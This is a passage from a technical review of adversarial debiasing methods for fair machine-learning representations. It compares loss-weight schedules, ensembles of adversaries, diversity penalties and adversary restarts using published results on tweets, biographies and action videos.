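Zhang and colleagues also raised α during training. When they trained a model to predict income from census records, they ran into poor local solutions, often closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted. Setting α = √t, where t is now the training step number, helped. They shrank the model's step size in proportion to 1/t, so the adversarial term's effect on each update still decreased. Between steps 100 and 10,000, α grows tenfold while α times the step size falls tenfold.

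The final model came close to equalized odds. The gap between men and women in true positive rate fell from 8.3 percentage points to 1.1, and the gap in false positive rate fell from 6.7 to 0.5, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The paper reports no comparison that isolates the effect of the schedule or the projection. It calls the training "touchy" because the wrong settings made it diverge quickly.

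A more recent method adjusts the weight automatically. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2025), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, predicted how admissions staff had scored university applicants, with low income and being the first in the family to attend university as protected attributes. After each pass through the data, they divide the lower group's rate of positive decisions by the higher group's and compare the ratio r with a target τ:

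λ ← λ + η(τ − r)/τ, kept between 0.1 and 1.0

Here η sets how fast λ changes. With a target of 0.90, a ratio of 0.81 and η = 0.5, λ rises by 0.05. When the ratio exceeds the target, λ falls. The upper limit may help prevent the kind of collapse that Elazar and Goldberg saw at λ = 5.

Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague's results do not establish their claim that the rule accounts for much of their method's success, because their method differed from the ordinary adversarial debiasing they compared it with in both the rule and the type of network. On the smaller data set, of 4,442 applications, their models were more accurate than the ordinary method (74.5–74.9%, against 70.2–74.1%) but less fair (a ratio of 86–90% for low-income applicants, against 97–99%). On the larger set, they were again more accurate, and were fairer or less fair depending on the optimiser.

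The rule also raises λ in response to unequal decisions, whether or not the adversary can detect anything. In the published algorithm, the adversary trains first and then stays fixed while the classifier trains against it for many passes. If the classifier defeats that fixed adversary but still makes unequal decisions, the rule keeps raising λ, even though the gradient that λ multiplies may no longer point towards fairer decisions.

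## Ensembles of adversaries

An ensemble is a set of adversaries trained at the same time on the same representation to predict the same protected attribute. Each is meant to detect different traces of that attribute. If one adversary relies on slang and another on spelling, for instance, the encoder has to hide both. Elazar and Goldberg thought this would suit text because language varies so much.

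### Three ways to combine adversaries

Write L_j for the loss of adversary j, out of k adversaries. Each adversary trains to lower its own loss, as before, but the encoder needs a single quantity to raise. Three papers define it differently:

- Elazar and Goldberg use the sum: λ(L₁ + … + L_k)
- Han and colleagues use the mean: (λ/k)(L₁ + … + L_k)
- Wu and colleagues use only the strongest adversary: λ times the smallest of L₁, …, L_k

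Suppose that λ = 1 and that there are five adversaries. Under the sum, an adversary that detects a trace of the attribute pushes the encoder to remove it with a strength of 0.3. The encoder then receives these pushes:

| What the adversaries detect | Sum | Mean | Strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detect the same trace | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One detects a trace, the others nothing | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
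| Each detects a different trace | 0.3 on each | 0.06 on each | 0.3 on one |

The first row shows a problem with the sum. If all k adversaries are identical, each with loss L, the sum is kλL, the same as for one adversary with weight kλ. Adding adversaries therefore also raises the weight, and either change could explain a better result. The mean keeps the total weight fixed, but with five adversaries, a trace that only one detects gets a fifth of the weight. Using only the strongest adversary avoids both problems, but the encoder then works on one trace at a time, and training on the main task can restore the others in the meantime.

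Wu and colleagues choose the strongest adversary again at each encoder update. In the version that rewards uncertainty, they choose the adversary with the most confident prediction, right or wrong, because one that is reliably wrong still separates two groups. They also gave their adversaries different widths. Larger ensembles improved the balance between privacy and action recognition on their videos.

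### Five adversaries compared with λ = 5

Elazar and Goldberg set λ to 1, so five identical adversaries would have been equivalent to one adversary at λ = 5. With a single adversary at that weight, sentiment accuracy stayed at 50%. With five adversaries, it was at 50% for the first five passes through the data, began to rise in the sixth and finished at 63.8%. With ten, the model could not learn the task. Ensembles therefore caused the same kind of instability as a heavy weight, but they needed a larger total weight to stop the model from learning.

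This suggests that the five adversaries were not identical. Suppose each adversary's gradient has one part that all five share and another that depends on its random starting weights. Multiplying a single adversary's gradient by 5 makes both parts five times larger. Adding five gradients also makes the shared part five times larger, but the individual parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so they grow only by a factor of about √5, or 2.2. The encoder would get an equally strong push in the shared direction, with less noise. Elazar and Goldberg did not test this explanation, and they apparently did only one run per setting, so the difference could also be due to chance.

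### Leakage with one, two, three and five adversaries

The table gives Elazar and Goldberg's leakage results in percentage points, with main-task accuracy in brackets. The tasks are the same as in their experiments with λ.

| Adversaries | Race | Gender | Age | Race, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 (64.7) | 8.5 (75.6) | 7.3 (72.5) | 10.6 (76.8) |
| 2 | 7.4 (62.4) | 6.4 (74.8) | 8.8 (72.8) | 20.8 (70.6) |
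| 3 | 6.5 (66.5) | 4.9 (75.3) | 6.7 (72.1) | 17.9 (73.6) |
| 5 | 4.8 (63.8) | 4.1 (74.3) | 5.7 (70.1) | 8.6 (71.5) |

Five adversaries left the least leakage in all four columns, which would happen by chance one time in 256 if the number of adversaries made no difference. The evidence within a single column is weaker. For race, the improvement of 1.2 points is within the margin of error of about 1.4. For gender, leakage fell with each increase in the number of adversaries, and the total fall of 4.4 points exceeds the wider margin of about 2.5 that allows for the small number of authors.

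Smaller ensembles were not reliably better than a single adversary. Two adversaries left more leakage than one in three of the four columns, and on the unbalanced data they left nearly as much as no adversary (20.8 points against 23.5). Five adversaries reduced leakage on the same data from 10.6 points to 8.6, but sentiment accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%. A single adversary at λ = 3 had the same accuracy and left 12.0 points.

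The adversaries' scores were a better guide to leakage with five adversaries than with one. With one, the attacker's score was further from 50% than the adversary's by 5.0 points for race, 8.0 for gender and 6.9 for age. With five, the differences were 2.6, 3.0 and 5.4 points.

One way to separate the effect of the number of adversaries from that of the loss weight is to compare each ensemble with a single adversary whose λ equals the number of adversaries in the ensemble. The next table gives the ensemble's leakage minus the single adversary's, so negative values mean less leakage with the ensemble.

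| Total weight | Race | Gender | Age | Race, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | +0.3 | +8.7 |
| 3 | −3.7 | −1.5 | +0.4 | +5.9 |
| 5 | single adversary failed | −2.4 | +2.5 | single adversary failed |

At a total weight of 2, the results on balanced data were almost the same, as they would be if both adversaries had learned the same thing. At higher weights, the ensembles did better for race and gender on balanced data, but worse for age. Overall, they left less leakage in only four of the ten comparisons. Their clearest advantage is that the model could still learn sentiment at a total weight of 5.

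Han and colleagues state that ensembles performed best among the remedies that Elazar and Goldberg tried. Ensembles did reach the lowest leakage for gender and race, on both balanced and unbalanced data. They also had fewer chances to do so by luck, because Elazar and Goldberg tried only three ensemble settings, against five larger adversary sizes and five other loss weights. For age, however, the best ensemble left 5.7 points of leakage, while a 500-unit adversary left 4.3 and λ = 5 left 3.2. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that no method was best in every case. Han and colleagues also cite their experiments as evidence that an ensemble can weaken the adversarial component, which fits the results for two adversaries.

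### Why random starts produce similar adversaries

Han and colleagues argue that different starting weights are not enough to make adversaries learn different things. The adversaries in their plain ensemble had the same architecture, input and optimiser, and they tended to learn similar representations. Ensembles of three, five and eight adversaries gave similar results.

Logistic adversaries that start with different weights can end up identical. Suppose that two groups are equally common and that the representation consists of two signals, each +1 or −1. The first indicates the group correctly 90% of the time and the second 70% of the time, with independent errors. The best weight for a signal that is right with probability a is ln(a/(1 − a)), which gives 2.20 for the first signal and 0.85 for the second. The loss has only one minimum, so an adversary that starts with all its weight on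 the first signal and one that starts with all its weight on the second both end up with these weights. A network with hidden layers can have many minima, but some of them are the same function with the hidden units in a different order.

### A penalty for learning the same thing

Han and colleagues added a penalty that each adversary pays for resembling the others. They adapted it from domain separation networks, a 2016 method for domain adaptation. The penalty compares the outputs of the adversaries' last hidden layers. Let H_j be a table of these outputs for adversary j, with one row for each tweet in the batch and one column for each hidden unit. The penalty is

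L_diff = λ_diff · Σ over i ≠ j of ‖H_iᵀ H_j‖²

Each entry of H_iᵀ H_j corresponds to a pair of hidden units, one from each adversary, and is the sum over tweets of the product of their outputs. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of these entries. It is zero when the two adversaries' hidden outputs are orthogonal, meaning that the products sum to zero for every pair of units.

Suppose there are two adversaries with one hidden unit each, and a batch of four tweets, the first two from group A and the last two from group B:

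| First adversary's outputs | Second adversary's outputs | Sum of products | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | 16 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is high for the identical pair in the first row. It is zero in the second row, where the adversaries respond to different features, but the second adversary's output does not help to predict the group. Two adversaries that are usually right tend to have similar outputs, so the penalty partly conflicts with accuracy. Han and colleagues found that a very large λ_diff made the adversaries underfit, which reduced main-task accuracy and widened the TPR and TNR gaps.

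In the last two rows, the penalty is lower even though the adversaries detect nothing new. In the third row, the adversaries are still identical, but their outputs are ten times smaller and the penalty is 10,000 times smaller. Larger weights in the output layer would restore the same predictions. Han and colleagues regard the preference for small outputs as an advantage and note that its strength is affected by weight decay, which discourages large weights. In the last row, one unit responds only to group A and the other only to group B. Both adversaries can identify every tweet's group from the same evidence, yet the penalty is zero.

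### Ten runs with plain and diverse ensembles

In Han and colleagues' experiment, a fixed DeepMoji encoder turned each tweet into 2,304 numbers, from which two trainable layers of 300 units produced the representation. Each adversary had two hidden layers of 256 units. Han and colleagues kept λ at 0.8, the value they had chosen for one adversary, and averaged the adversaries' losses, so adding adversaries did not raise the total weight. Their plain ensemble had three adversaries, which gave it about as many parameters as the diverse one. The attackers were linear classifiers. The table gives averages over ten runs, as percentages or percentage points, with standard deviations where the differences between ensembles matter.

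| | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Attacker on representation | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 | 84.3 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 2.2 |
| Plain ensemble | 74.1 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 | 85.3 ± 0.5 | 63.2 ± 3.6 |
| Diverse ensemble | 74.5 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 | 84.5 ± 0.5 | 61.1 ± 2.3 |

The plain ensemble was no better than one adversary. Its average TPR gap was 1.0 point smaller and its average TNR gap was 3.2 points larger, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each difference. The diverse ensemble reduced the TPR gap by 4.6 points and the TNR gap by 3.8 compared with one adversary, about three standard errors each. Its gaps also varied less from run to run.

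None of this made race much harder to recover from the representation. The attacker predicted race correctly 84.5% of the time with the diverse ensemble and 84.3% with one adversary, compared with 85.6% without any. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the fixed encoder. But the two trainable layers after it could in principle have discarded race, and the adversaries had enough capacity to represent anything a linear attacker learns. The adversaries' low learning rate may have been a bigger obstacle.

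The diverse ensemble had an extra setting to tune, λ_diff, which may account for some of its advantage. Han and colleagues searched values from 0.0001 to 10,000 and chose about 5,000. The best value depends on the number of adversaries, because the penalty is a sum over every pair of adversaries. Three adversaries form 3 pairs and eight form 28, so the same λ_diff gives the penalty about nine times as much weight in the larger ensemble, which again confounds the number of adversaries with weight.

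### Later tests of diverse ensembles

Two papers compared one adversary with a diverse ensemble over five runs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, retuned both methods in a shared software framework. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, chose the fairest model that lost no more than 5 or 10 points of accuracy on development data. Both used the tweets and a set of short biographies. The main task for the biographies is to predict which of 28 professions a person has. Fairness is 100 minus the root mean square of the TPR gaps across labels. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then fairness.

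| Data and selection rule | One adversary | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, retuned | 75.6, 89.3 | 75.6, 90.4 |
| Biographies by gender, retuned | 81.7, 90.7 | 81.9, 90.6 |
| Tweets, 5-point loss allowed | 68.1, 92.9 | 71.9, 94.7 |
| Tweets, 10-point loss allowed | 62.5, 93.2 | 64.1, 95.9 |
| Biographies by gender and wealth, 5-point loss allowed | 77.2, 62.0 | 78.1, 62.6 |
| Biographies by gender and wealth, 10-point loss allowed | 74.6, 62.9 | 73.4, 68.8 |

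After retuning, the diverse ensemble was about one point fairer than a single adversary on tweets and no fairer on biographies. Tuning mattered much more than the number of adversaries. On the same scale, the 2021 results on tweets give a fairness of about 78 for one adversary and 82 for the diverse ensemble, while the retuned single adversary reached 89.3. Shen and colleagues also implemented the plain ensemble, but left it out of the comparison because the diverse one had already outperformed it.

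The 2022 results with a limit on lost accuracy are harder to interpret. On tweets, with a 5-point loss allowed, the single adversary's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.1 points, which suggests that one run failed completely. Four runs at 72.6% and one at 50% would give almost exactly the published mean and spread. A failed model that labels every tweet "happy" has no TPR gap, so it scores a perfect 100 for fairness, and one such score with four of about 91 would closely match the published fairness figures. Without the failed run, the diverse ensemble's lead in fairness would grow from 1.8 points to about 3.5, but its lead in accuracy would disappear. With a 10-point loss allowed, each method's figures are consistent with two failed runs out of five, so diversity probably did not prevent collapse.

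An ensemble also has more weights than one adversary of the same design, so some of its advantage might come from capacity. Han and colleagues tested a larger single adversary with about 680,000 weights instead of 181,000. On tweets, with a 5-point loss allowed, the model trained against it reached an accuracy of 72.5% and a fairness of 92.0. Its distance from a perfect score on both measures was 28.7, almost the same as the diverse ensemble's 28.6, but it was more accurate and less fair. On the biographies, the diverse ensemble came closer to a perfect score under both limits.

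The rule for selecting one model per method can determine which method looks better. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, tried seven selection rules on the biographies. The diverse ensemble came closer to a perfect score under five of them and the single adversary under two. To avoid having to select a model, they also measured the area under each method's curve of accuracy against fairness. The diverse ensemble scored 44.5 and the single adversary 43.6. The advantage is small, and all these later tests share authors with the paper that introduced the diverse ensemble.

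### Other ways to make adversaries differ

A more direct approach is to give each adversary different inputs. *Censoring Representations with Multiple-Adversaries over Random Subspaces* gives each adversary a random part of the representation, and reports better results than earlier methods on three tasks that involve hiding users' identities. An adversary whose input leaves out the strongest signal has to learn from weaker ones, but it can also miss patterns that span several coordinates. In the exclusive-or example, the groups differ only in whether two signs agree, so an adversary given only one sign can't learn anything about group membership.

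Adversaries can also train on different examples. In the 2022 paper, Han and colleagues tested a separate adversary for each main-task label, which matches equalized odds more closely. On the biographies with a 5-point loss allowed, fairness was 65.5 with separate adversaries, 62.0 with one adversary and 62.6 with the diverse ensemble. The results varied too much between runs for five runs to establish whether separate adversaries improve fairness. Separate adversaries also cannot share what they learn across labels, which is a drawback for rare professions.

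Several adversaries can also target different protected attributes, but adding one for a second attribute can make the first easier to recover. In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) trained language models to detect mentions in the PAN16 tweets while hiding gender, age or both. With a small BERT model, attackers predicted gender with 54.6% balanced accuracy when the only adversary targeted gender, and 59.1% when a second adversary targeted age. With a larger BERT model, accuracy fell slightly, from 53.8% to 52.0%. Adding the gender adversary increased leakage of age in both models. Kumar and colleagues trained five attackers on each finished model and reported the result of the most successful one.

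*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) suggests training against adversaries of increasing complexity as future work. Many recent applications still use a single adversary. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes adversarial debiasing in the fairness toolkit AIF360, where one adversary predicts the protected attribute from the model's decisions. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025), which ranks areas of Bangladesh for flood aid, attaches one adversary to the representation. *FairITR* does the same and proves that its treatment decisions would be independent of the protected attribute at the global optimum of the adversarial game, though training may not reach it.

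## Reinitialising and retraining the adversary

A restart replaces the adversary's weights with random ones part-way through training, so it must learn again to predict the protected attribute from the current representation. The two main tests of restarts had mixed results. Elazar and Goldberg found no improvement on tweets. Wu and colleagues, who trained a filter to hide people's identity in videos, found that restarting one adversary reduced leakage more than adding seven others, but the benefit was small or absent on their other data.

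### An encoder fitted to one adversary

Wu and colleagues introduced restarts to prevent "trivial overfitting", in which the encoder learns only to confuse the adversary's current weights. Suppose the representation is a single number h, which is 5 for group A and 1 for group B, and the adversary has one hidden unit, u = max(0, h − 3). The unit outputs 2 for group A and 0 for group B, so the adversary can distinguish the groups. The reversed gradient pushes h down for group A. Once h falls below 3, say to 2.9, the unit outputs 0 for both groups and the adversary does no better than chance.

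More training would not help this adversary. A unit that outputs 0 for every example has a gradient of zero, so its weights do not change and the encoder receives no adversarial gradient. Yet any threshold between 1 and 2.9 still separates the groups perfectly, and a new network with a few randomly initialised units would probably find one.

Real adversaries have hundreds of units, which rarely all switch off at once, so the effect would usually be partial. But the example shows how a restart differs from training the adversary for longer. A restart can help only when the old weights are a worse starting point than random ones. A logistic adversary's loss has a single minimum, so training reaches the same weights from either starting point, and a restart only wastes time.

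In their extended study, Wu and colleagues give a similar reason for restarts. They compare the problem to mode collapse, in which an image generator trained against an adversary gets stuck producing only a few kinds of image.

### What the encoder does while the adversary learns

A newly reset adversary performs at chance. Methods for renewing or strengthening an adversary differ mainly in what happens to the encoder while the adversary catches up.

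| Procedure | Adversary | Encoder in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Reset only | Gets random weights | Keeps training against the new adversary |
| Reset and retrain | Gets random weights, then trains from scratch | Stays fixed |
| More adversary steps | Keeps its weights but takes several steps for each encoder step | Stays fixed during those steps |
| Random resets in an ensemble | Some members get random weights | Keeps training against all members |

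Training the encoder against a newly reset adversary can do harm. Suppose the encoder outputs h = 1 for group A and h = −1 for group B, and the new adversary predicts group A with probability σ(w·h), where w is random. If w = 0.2, an example from group A gets a probability of 0.55, and gradient reversal at λ = 1 pushes h by (0.55 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.09, towards the other group. If w = −0.2, the probability is 0.45 and the push is +0.11, which moves the groups further apart. Both signs are equally likely, so the encoder learns nothing useful on average until the adversary has learned the right sign. The entropy loss, which rewards the encoder for making the adversary uncertain, gives a weaker push of −0.01, but it is towards the other group whichever sign w has.

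Keeping the encoder fixed avoids the problem. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* offers a more gradual solution, although it does not propose it for restarts. It scales the adversary's influence by

d = max(0, a − g) / (1 − g)

where a is the adversary's accuracy on the current batch and g is the share of the larger group. In a balanced batch, d is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.5 at 75% and 1 at 100%. A newly reset adversary would therefore have no influence until it beat guessing. Neither would an adversary that was reliably wrong, even though its predictions would still separate the groups.

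The same paper explains why the number of adversary steps is hard to choose. If the two networks take turns, a large adversary may never become accurate, because it needs many batches to converge and the encoder changes in the meantime. If the adversary trains for a long time before every encoder step, it may become so accurate that its gradient almost vanishes.

The ratio of adversary steps to encoder steps varies widely. Edwards and Storkey alternated single steps, while Paul and colleagues took five adversary steps for every two encoder steps. A related privacy defence trains a classifier against an attack model that tries to work out which records were in the training data, and it used a much higher ratio. *A Cautionary Tale* (2023) found that the defence's released code did not follow the published algorithm. The code trained the attack model for 52 batches and then the classifier for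 two, although a bug made the effective ratio about 22 to 1. Switching between the networks more often gave the best results.

The length of each turn matters as well as the ratio of adversary to encoder batches. Training the adversary for 220 batches and the encoder for 10 has the same ratio as 22 and 1, but by the tenth encoder step the adversary is ten steps out of date. A faster learning rate for the adversary, such as the fivefold rate in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, takes less compute than extra steps, but each update still uses only one batch.

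Two other methods change the procedure more fundamentally. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) uses kernel ridge regression as the adversary, which has an exact solution and so needs no iterative training. Stacking, the other technique in the dampening paper, freezes the trained encoder and trains a new one on its output. The new encoder has no access to the original input, so it cannot recover information that the frozen encoder discarded. This limits the cycling described earlier, but does not help if the first encoder disguised the attribute rather than removed it.

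### Resets on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary's weights every t epochs. Separately, they tried training the adversary alone for t epochs before letting its gradient reach the encoder. Neither change improved on their larger adversaries, higher loss weights or ensembles. They report this in one sentence, without giving the value of t, the tasks they used or the resulting leakage.

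This leaves open whether restarts improved on a single ordinary adversary. For gender, the ordinary adversary left 8.5 points of leakage and the best ensemble left 4.1, so a restart that reduced leakage to 5 points would clearly have improved on the ordinary adversary but not on the ensemble.

Elazar and Goldberg also do not describe keeping the encoder fixed after a reset. For race, they trained on 166,000 tweets in batches of 32, or about 5,200 updates per epoch. That gave a reset adversary plenty of time to learn, but the encoder was apparently changing throughout, as it had with the original adversary. Training the adversary alone at the start gives it only a temporary advantage, because it can fall behind again once the encoder begins to respond.

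Their attacker, trained from random weights on a fixed encoder, detected leakage that the adversary had not. This is only half of the missing experiment, because a full restart would then train the encoder against the new network.

### Hiding identity in action videos

Wu and colleagues first tested restarts on SBU, a collection of videos in which seven people perform eight kinds of two-person interaction, such as pushing. The main task is to recognise the interaction, and the protected attribute is which of 13 pairs of actors is on screen. Identity is unusually easy to recognise in these videos because the actors wear the same distinctive clothes across videos. Even after the researchers shrank the frames by a factor of 28, a network identified the pair 90.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for random guessing.

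The encoder is a small network that turns each frame into an altered frame of the same size. The adversaries are MobileNets, a family of compact image classifiers. Wu and colleagues' extended study gives this procedure for the entropy loss:

1. At every hundredth iteration, give all adversaries random weights.
2. Update the encoder once, using the main task and the most confident adversary.
3. Train the encoder and the action classifier on the main task until validation accuracy passes 85%.
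4. Train each adversary until its accuracy on the training videos passes 99%.

Training lasts 800 iterations, so there are eight resets, the last in the final iteration. The written description instead suggests resetting the adversary when the adversarial loss stops improving, and keeping the encoder fixed until the new adversary is strong. In the pseudocode, the encoder first takes one step against the untrained adversary. This affects only one adversarial step in a hundred, and the entropy loss makes that step nearly harmless, so the difference probably matters little.

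The fourth step applies with or without restarts, so the adversary that was never reset also trained to high accuracy between encoder updates, unlike the adversary on tweets, whose accuracy stayed near chance. However, each restart triggers a long period of extra training, and Wu and colleagues did not test the never-reset adversary with the same number of extra steps.

### Scoring by the best of ten attackers

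To measure leakage, Wu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained ten new image classifiers on the altered training videos. They tested each on altered test videos and reported the highest accuracy. The ten were four ResNets, two Inception networks and four MobileNets, none of which had served as an adversary. Eight started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, and the other two from random weights in case the pretrained weights were a poor starting point for altered frames.

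With one adversary and no restarts, the ten attackers' scores ranged from 60.6% to 73.6%, so using only one attacker could have understated the leakage by up to 13 points. Taking the highest of ten noisy scores slightly inflates the result on average, but this affects runs with and without restarts alike. All ten of Wu and colleagues' attackers were convolutional networks, while Parikh and colleagues used a more varied set that included logistic regression and decision trees.

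The table gives the results for SBU with the entropy loss, in per cent. On raw video, the best attacker scored 99.5% and action accuracy was 88.8%.

| Adversaries | Best attacker, no restarts | Best attacker, restarts | Actions, no restarts | Actions, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 60.5 | 83.2 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 72.4 | 57.9 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 54.6 | 82.7 | 78.0 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 47.7 | 80.8 | 82.2 |

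With one adversary, restarts lowered the best attacker's accuracy by 13.1 points, and all ten attackers did worse. Using eight adversaries without restarts lowered it by 6.4 points. Combining the two changes lowered it by 25.9 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Even then, the best attacker identified the pair about six times as often as random guessing would.

The eight adversaries also differed in width, so the benefit of the ensemble may come partly from its variety or from its larger members. The runs with and without restarts used the same set of networks, so the differences in width do not affect the comparison between them.

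Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the 2018 study compared training with and without restarts for ten ensemble sizes, from 1 to 18 adversaries. Restarts lowered the best attacker's accuracy at every size, by 12 to 25 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be luck. Training with a single restarted adversary even left the best attacker less accurate (60.5%) than training with 18 adversaries without restarts (64.2%).

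The benefit of very large ensembles is less certain. The 2018 text reports a best result of 41.8%, for 18 adversaries with restarts. But the full table lists a ResNet that scored 50.6% on the same videos, which should have been the reported result under the best-of-ten rule. With 10 and 12 adversaries, one attacker reached 57% or 58% while none of the others passed 46%. Unless these figures are misprints, adding adversaries beyond eight did not reliably reduce leakage.

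The extended study's SBU figures for the entropy loss match those from 2018 to within rounding, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and are not an independent replication. The stated settings differ, however. The 2018 paper trains each adversary to 95% accuracy and the action classifier to 90%, while the extended study trains them to 99% and 85%.

### Other losses and other videos

Wu and colleagues also tested restarts with gradient reversal and with a method based on K-Beam, which keeps several adversaries and trains the encoder to raise the loss of the strongest. They added two larger action video datasets, UCF101 and HMDB51. Each cell shows the best attacker's score first without restarts and then with them.

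| Encoder's loss | SBU | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal, 1 adversary | 85.4, 84.3 | 35.9, 36.3 | 71.4, 70.5 |
| K-Beam, 2 adversaries | 87.7, 80.6 | 40.4, 39.5 | 71.0, 69.3 |
| K-Beam, 8 adversaries | 80.2, 80.3 | 38.4, 37.5 | 72.0, 71.3 |
| Entropy, 1 adversary | 73.6, 60.5 | 40.7, 38.4 | 70.1, 70.4 |
| Entropy, 8 adversaries | 67.2, 47.7 | 38.3, 34.5 | 70.5, 70.1 |

On SBU, restarts made little difference with gradient reversal. The best attacker's accuracy fell by 1.1 points, while action accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.8%.

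UCF101 has no privacy labels, so the adversaries and attackers used a separate collection of photographs, passed through the same encoder. The seven protected attributes included semi-nudity, occupation and personal relationships. Attackers were scored by mean average precision, which measures how well an attacker ranks photographs that have an attribute above those that don't. The score on raw images was 45.5.

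Restarts lowered this score in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 3.8 points, and never reduced action accuracy. This modest but fairly consistent gain looks weaker in the 2018 results for all ten attackers. With one adversary, restarts lowered the best attacker's score from 40.7 to 38.4 but raised the average from 35.1 to 35.8. The ensemble sizes are also in doubt, because the extended study reports the same attacker scores for four and eight adversaries as the 2018 paper reports for three and four.

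On HMDB51, restarts lowered the score in five comparisons and raised it in four, with an average fall of 0.2 points. With the entropy loss and four or eight adversaries, action accuracy also fell by about 3 points. The attackers had trained on photographs, and Wu and colleagues tested them without further training on 515 videos labelled for skin color, face, gender, nudity and relationship. This test may be too insensitive to detect a benefit. Blacking out a box around each person still left a score of 68.9, so the models trained without restarts, which scored around 70 to 72, had little room to improve.

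### Why the results differ

Retraining is an obvious explanation, but it cannot be a sufficient one. Wu and colleagues trained every new adversary to high accuracy between encoder updates and set its learning rate to 100 times the encoder's, while Elazar and Goldberg apparently reset the adversary and carried on as before. However, Wu and colleagues followed the same procedure with gradient reversal and gained only 1.1 points on SBU.

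An explanation based on the loss fits the results better. Elazar and Goldberg also used gradient reversal, so on this reading the two studies largely agree, and restarts need a different loss to be effective. The entropy loss does make better use of a strong adversary. When a two-group adversary gives the true group a probability of 0.99, the entropy loss gives the encoder a gradient about 4.5 times as large as gradient reversal does. But this is true of any accurate adversary, restarted or not. K-Beam also complicates the explanation, since it doesn't use entropy, yet restarts still lowered the attacker's accuracy by about 7 points with two or four adversaries.

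The small dataset may also matter. With only 13 pairs of actors, an adversary could reach 99% training accuracy partly by memorising individual clips. Its gradient would then be a poor guide to what identifies people in new videos. A restart would erase what it had memorised. Wu and colleagues do not report their adversaries' accuracy on new videos, which would have helped to test this explanation.

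Another possible reason is how the data encode the attribute. An actor's clothes are visible in nearly every frame, so the encoder is constantly trained to disguise them. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that race leaked through rare words, and a restart does not make those words appear more often in training. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference within their own videos, where training with restarts and four adversaries reduced attackers' ability to detect visible faces much more than their ability to detect gender. The researchers attribute this to the many cues to gender in bodies, clothes and hair.

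Finally, an improvement would have been harder to detect on tweets than on SBU. On tweets, the ordinary adversary left only 6.0 points of race leakage, and any difference had a margin of error of about 1.4 points. On SBU, the best attacker was still 66 points above chance before restarts.

### Random resets within an ensemble

Kehrenberg and colleagues reset a few adversaries at a time. For coloured digits they used five adversaries and gave each a 20% chance of a reset at the end of every epoch. For photographs of faces they used ten adversaries and a 33% chance. An adversary therefore lasted five epochs on average in the first case and three in the second. (Another passage in their appendix puts the resets after each "iteration", but an adversary that lasted only a few batches could hardly learn anything.)

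This makes it less important to keep the encoder fixed. The chance that all five adversaries reset together is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so some trained adversaries almost always remain to guide the encoder. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, reset every adversary at once. Staggered resets also keep the adversaries at different stages of training, which helps them stay different.

They did not isolate the effect of the resets. They report no run of the same ensemble without resets, and no run of a single adversary with resets on the image data. They also judged their models by the accuracy and fairness of a classifier trained on the encoder's output, and did not train attackers to recover colour or gender. Their results show that a system with random resets can work well, but the resets may have contributed little to its performance.

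Recent work has mostly not examined restarts. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* presents the lack of separate training steps for the adversary as an advantage of gradient reversal, and *Accuracy Is Not Enough* also trains its adversary jointly with the main model. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* contrasts gradient reversal with a technique that alternates rounds of training, but neither involves a reset. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to train the same model with and without restarts and then attack both versions.

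## Leakage and unfair decisions compared

People strengthen adversaries for three purposes. The first is privacy, meaning that nobody who holds the representation should be able to recover the protected attribute. The second is for the model itself to make fair decisions, and the third is for classifiers built later on the same representation to do so too. A stronger adversary can improve privacy, as measured by leakage, without making decisions fairer, or do the reverse.

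Whether a representation can be reused fairly depends on who uses it. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells representations to companies, some of which care only about accuracy while others want to discriminate. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) adds users who look for a fair classifier and only need one to exist. Protecting against deliberate discrimination is as demanding as protecting privacy, because the statistical distance Δ determines both the largest possible demographic parity gap and the best attacker's accuracy.

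### Fair decisions from a leaky representation

Suppose a tweet's representation is two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The sign of h₁ gives the correct sentiment for 80% of happy tweets and 80% of sad tweets in each group. The value of h₂ is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, so an attacker can read the group from it every time. A classifier that labels a tweet happy whenever h₁ is positive still has a TPR and a TNR of 80% in both groups, so both gaps are zero.

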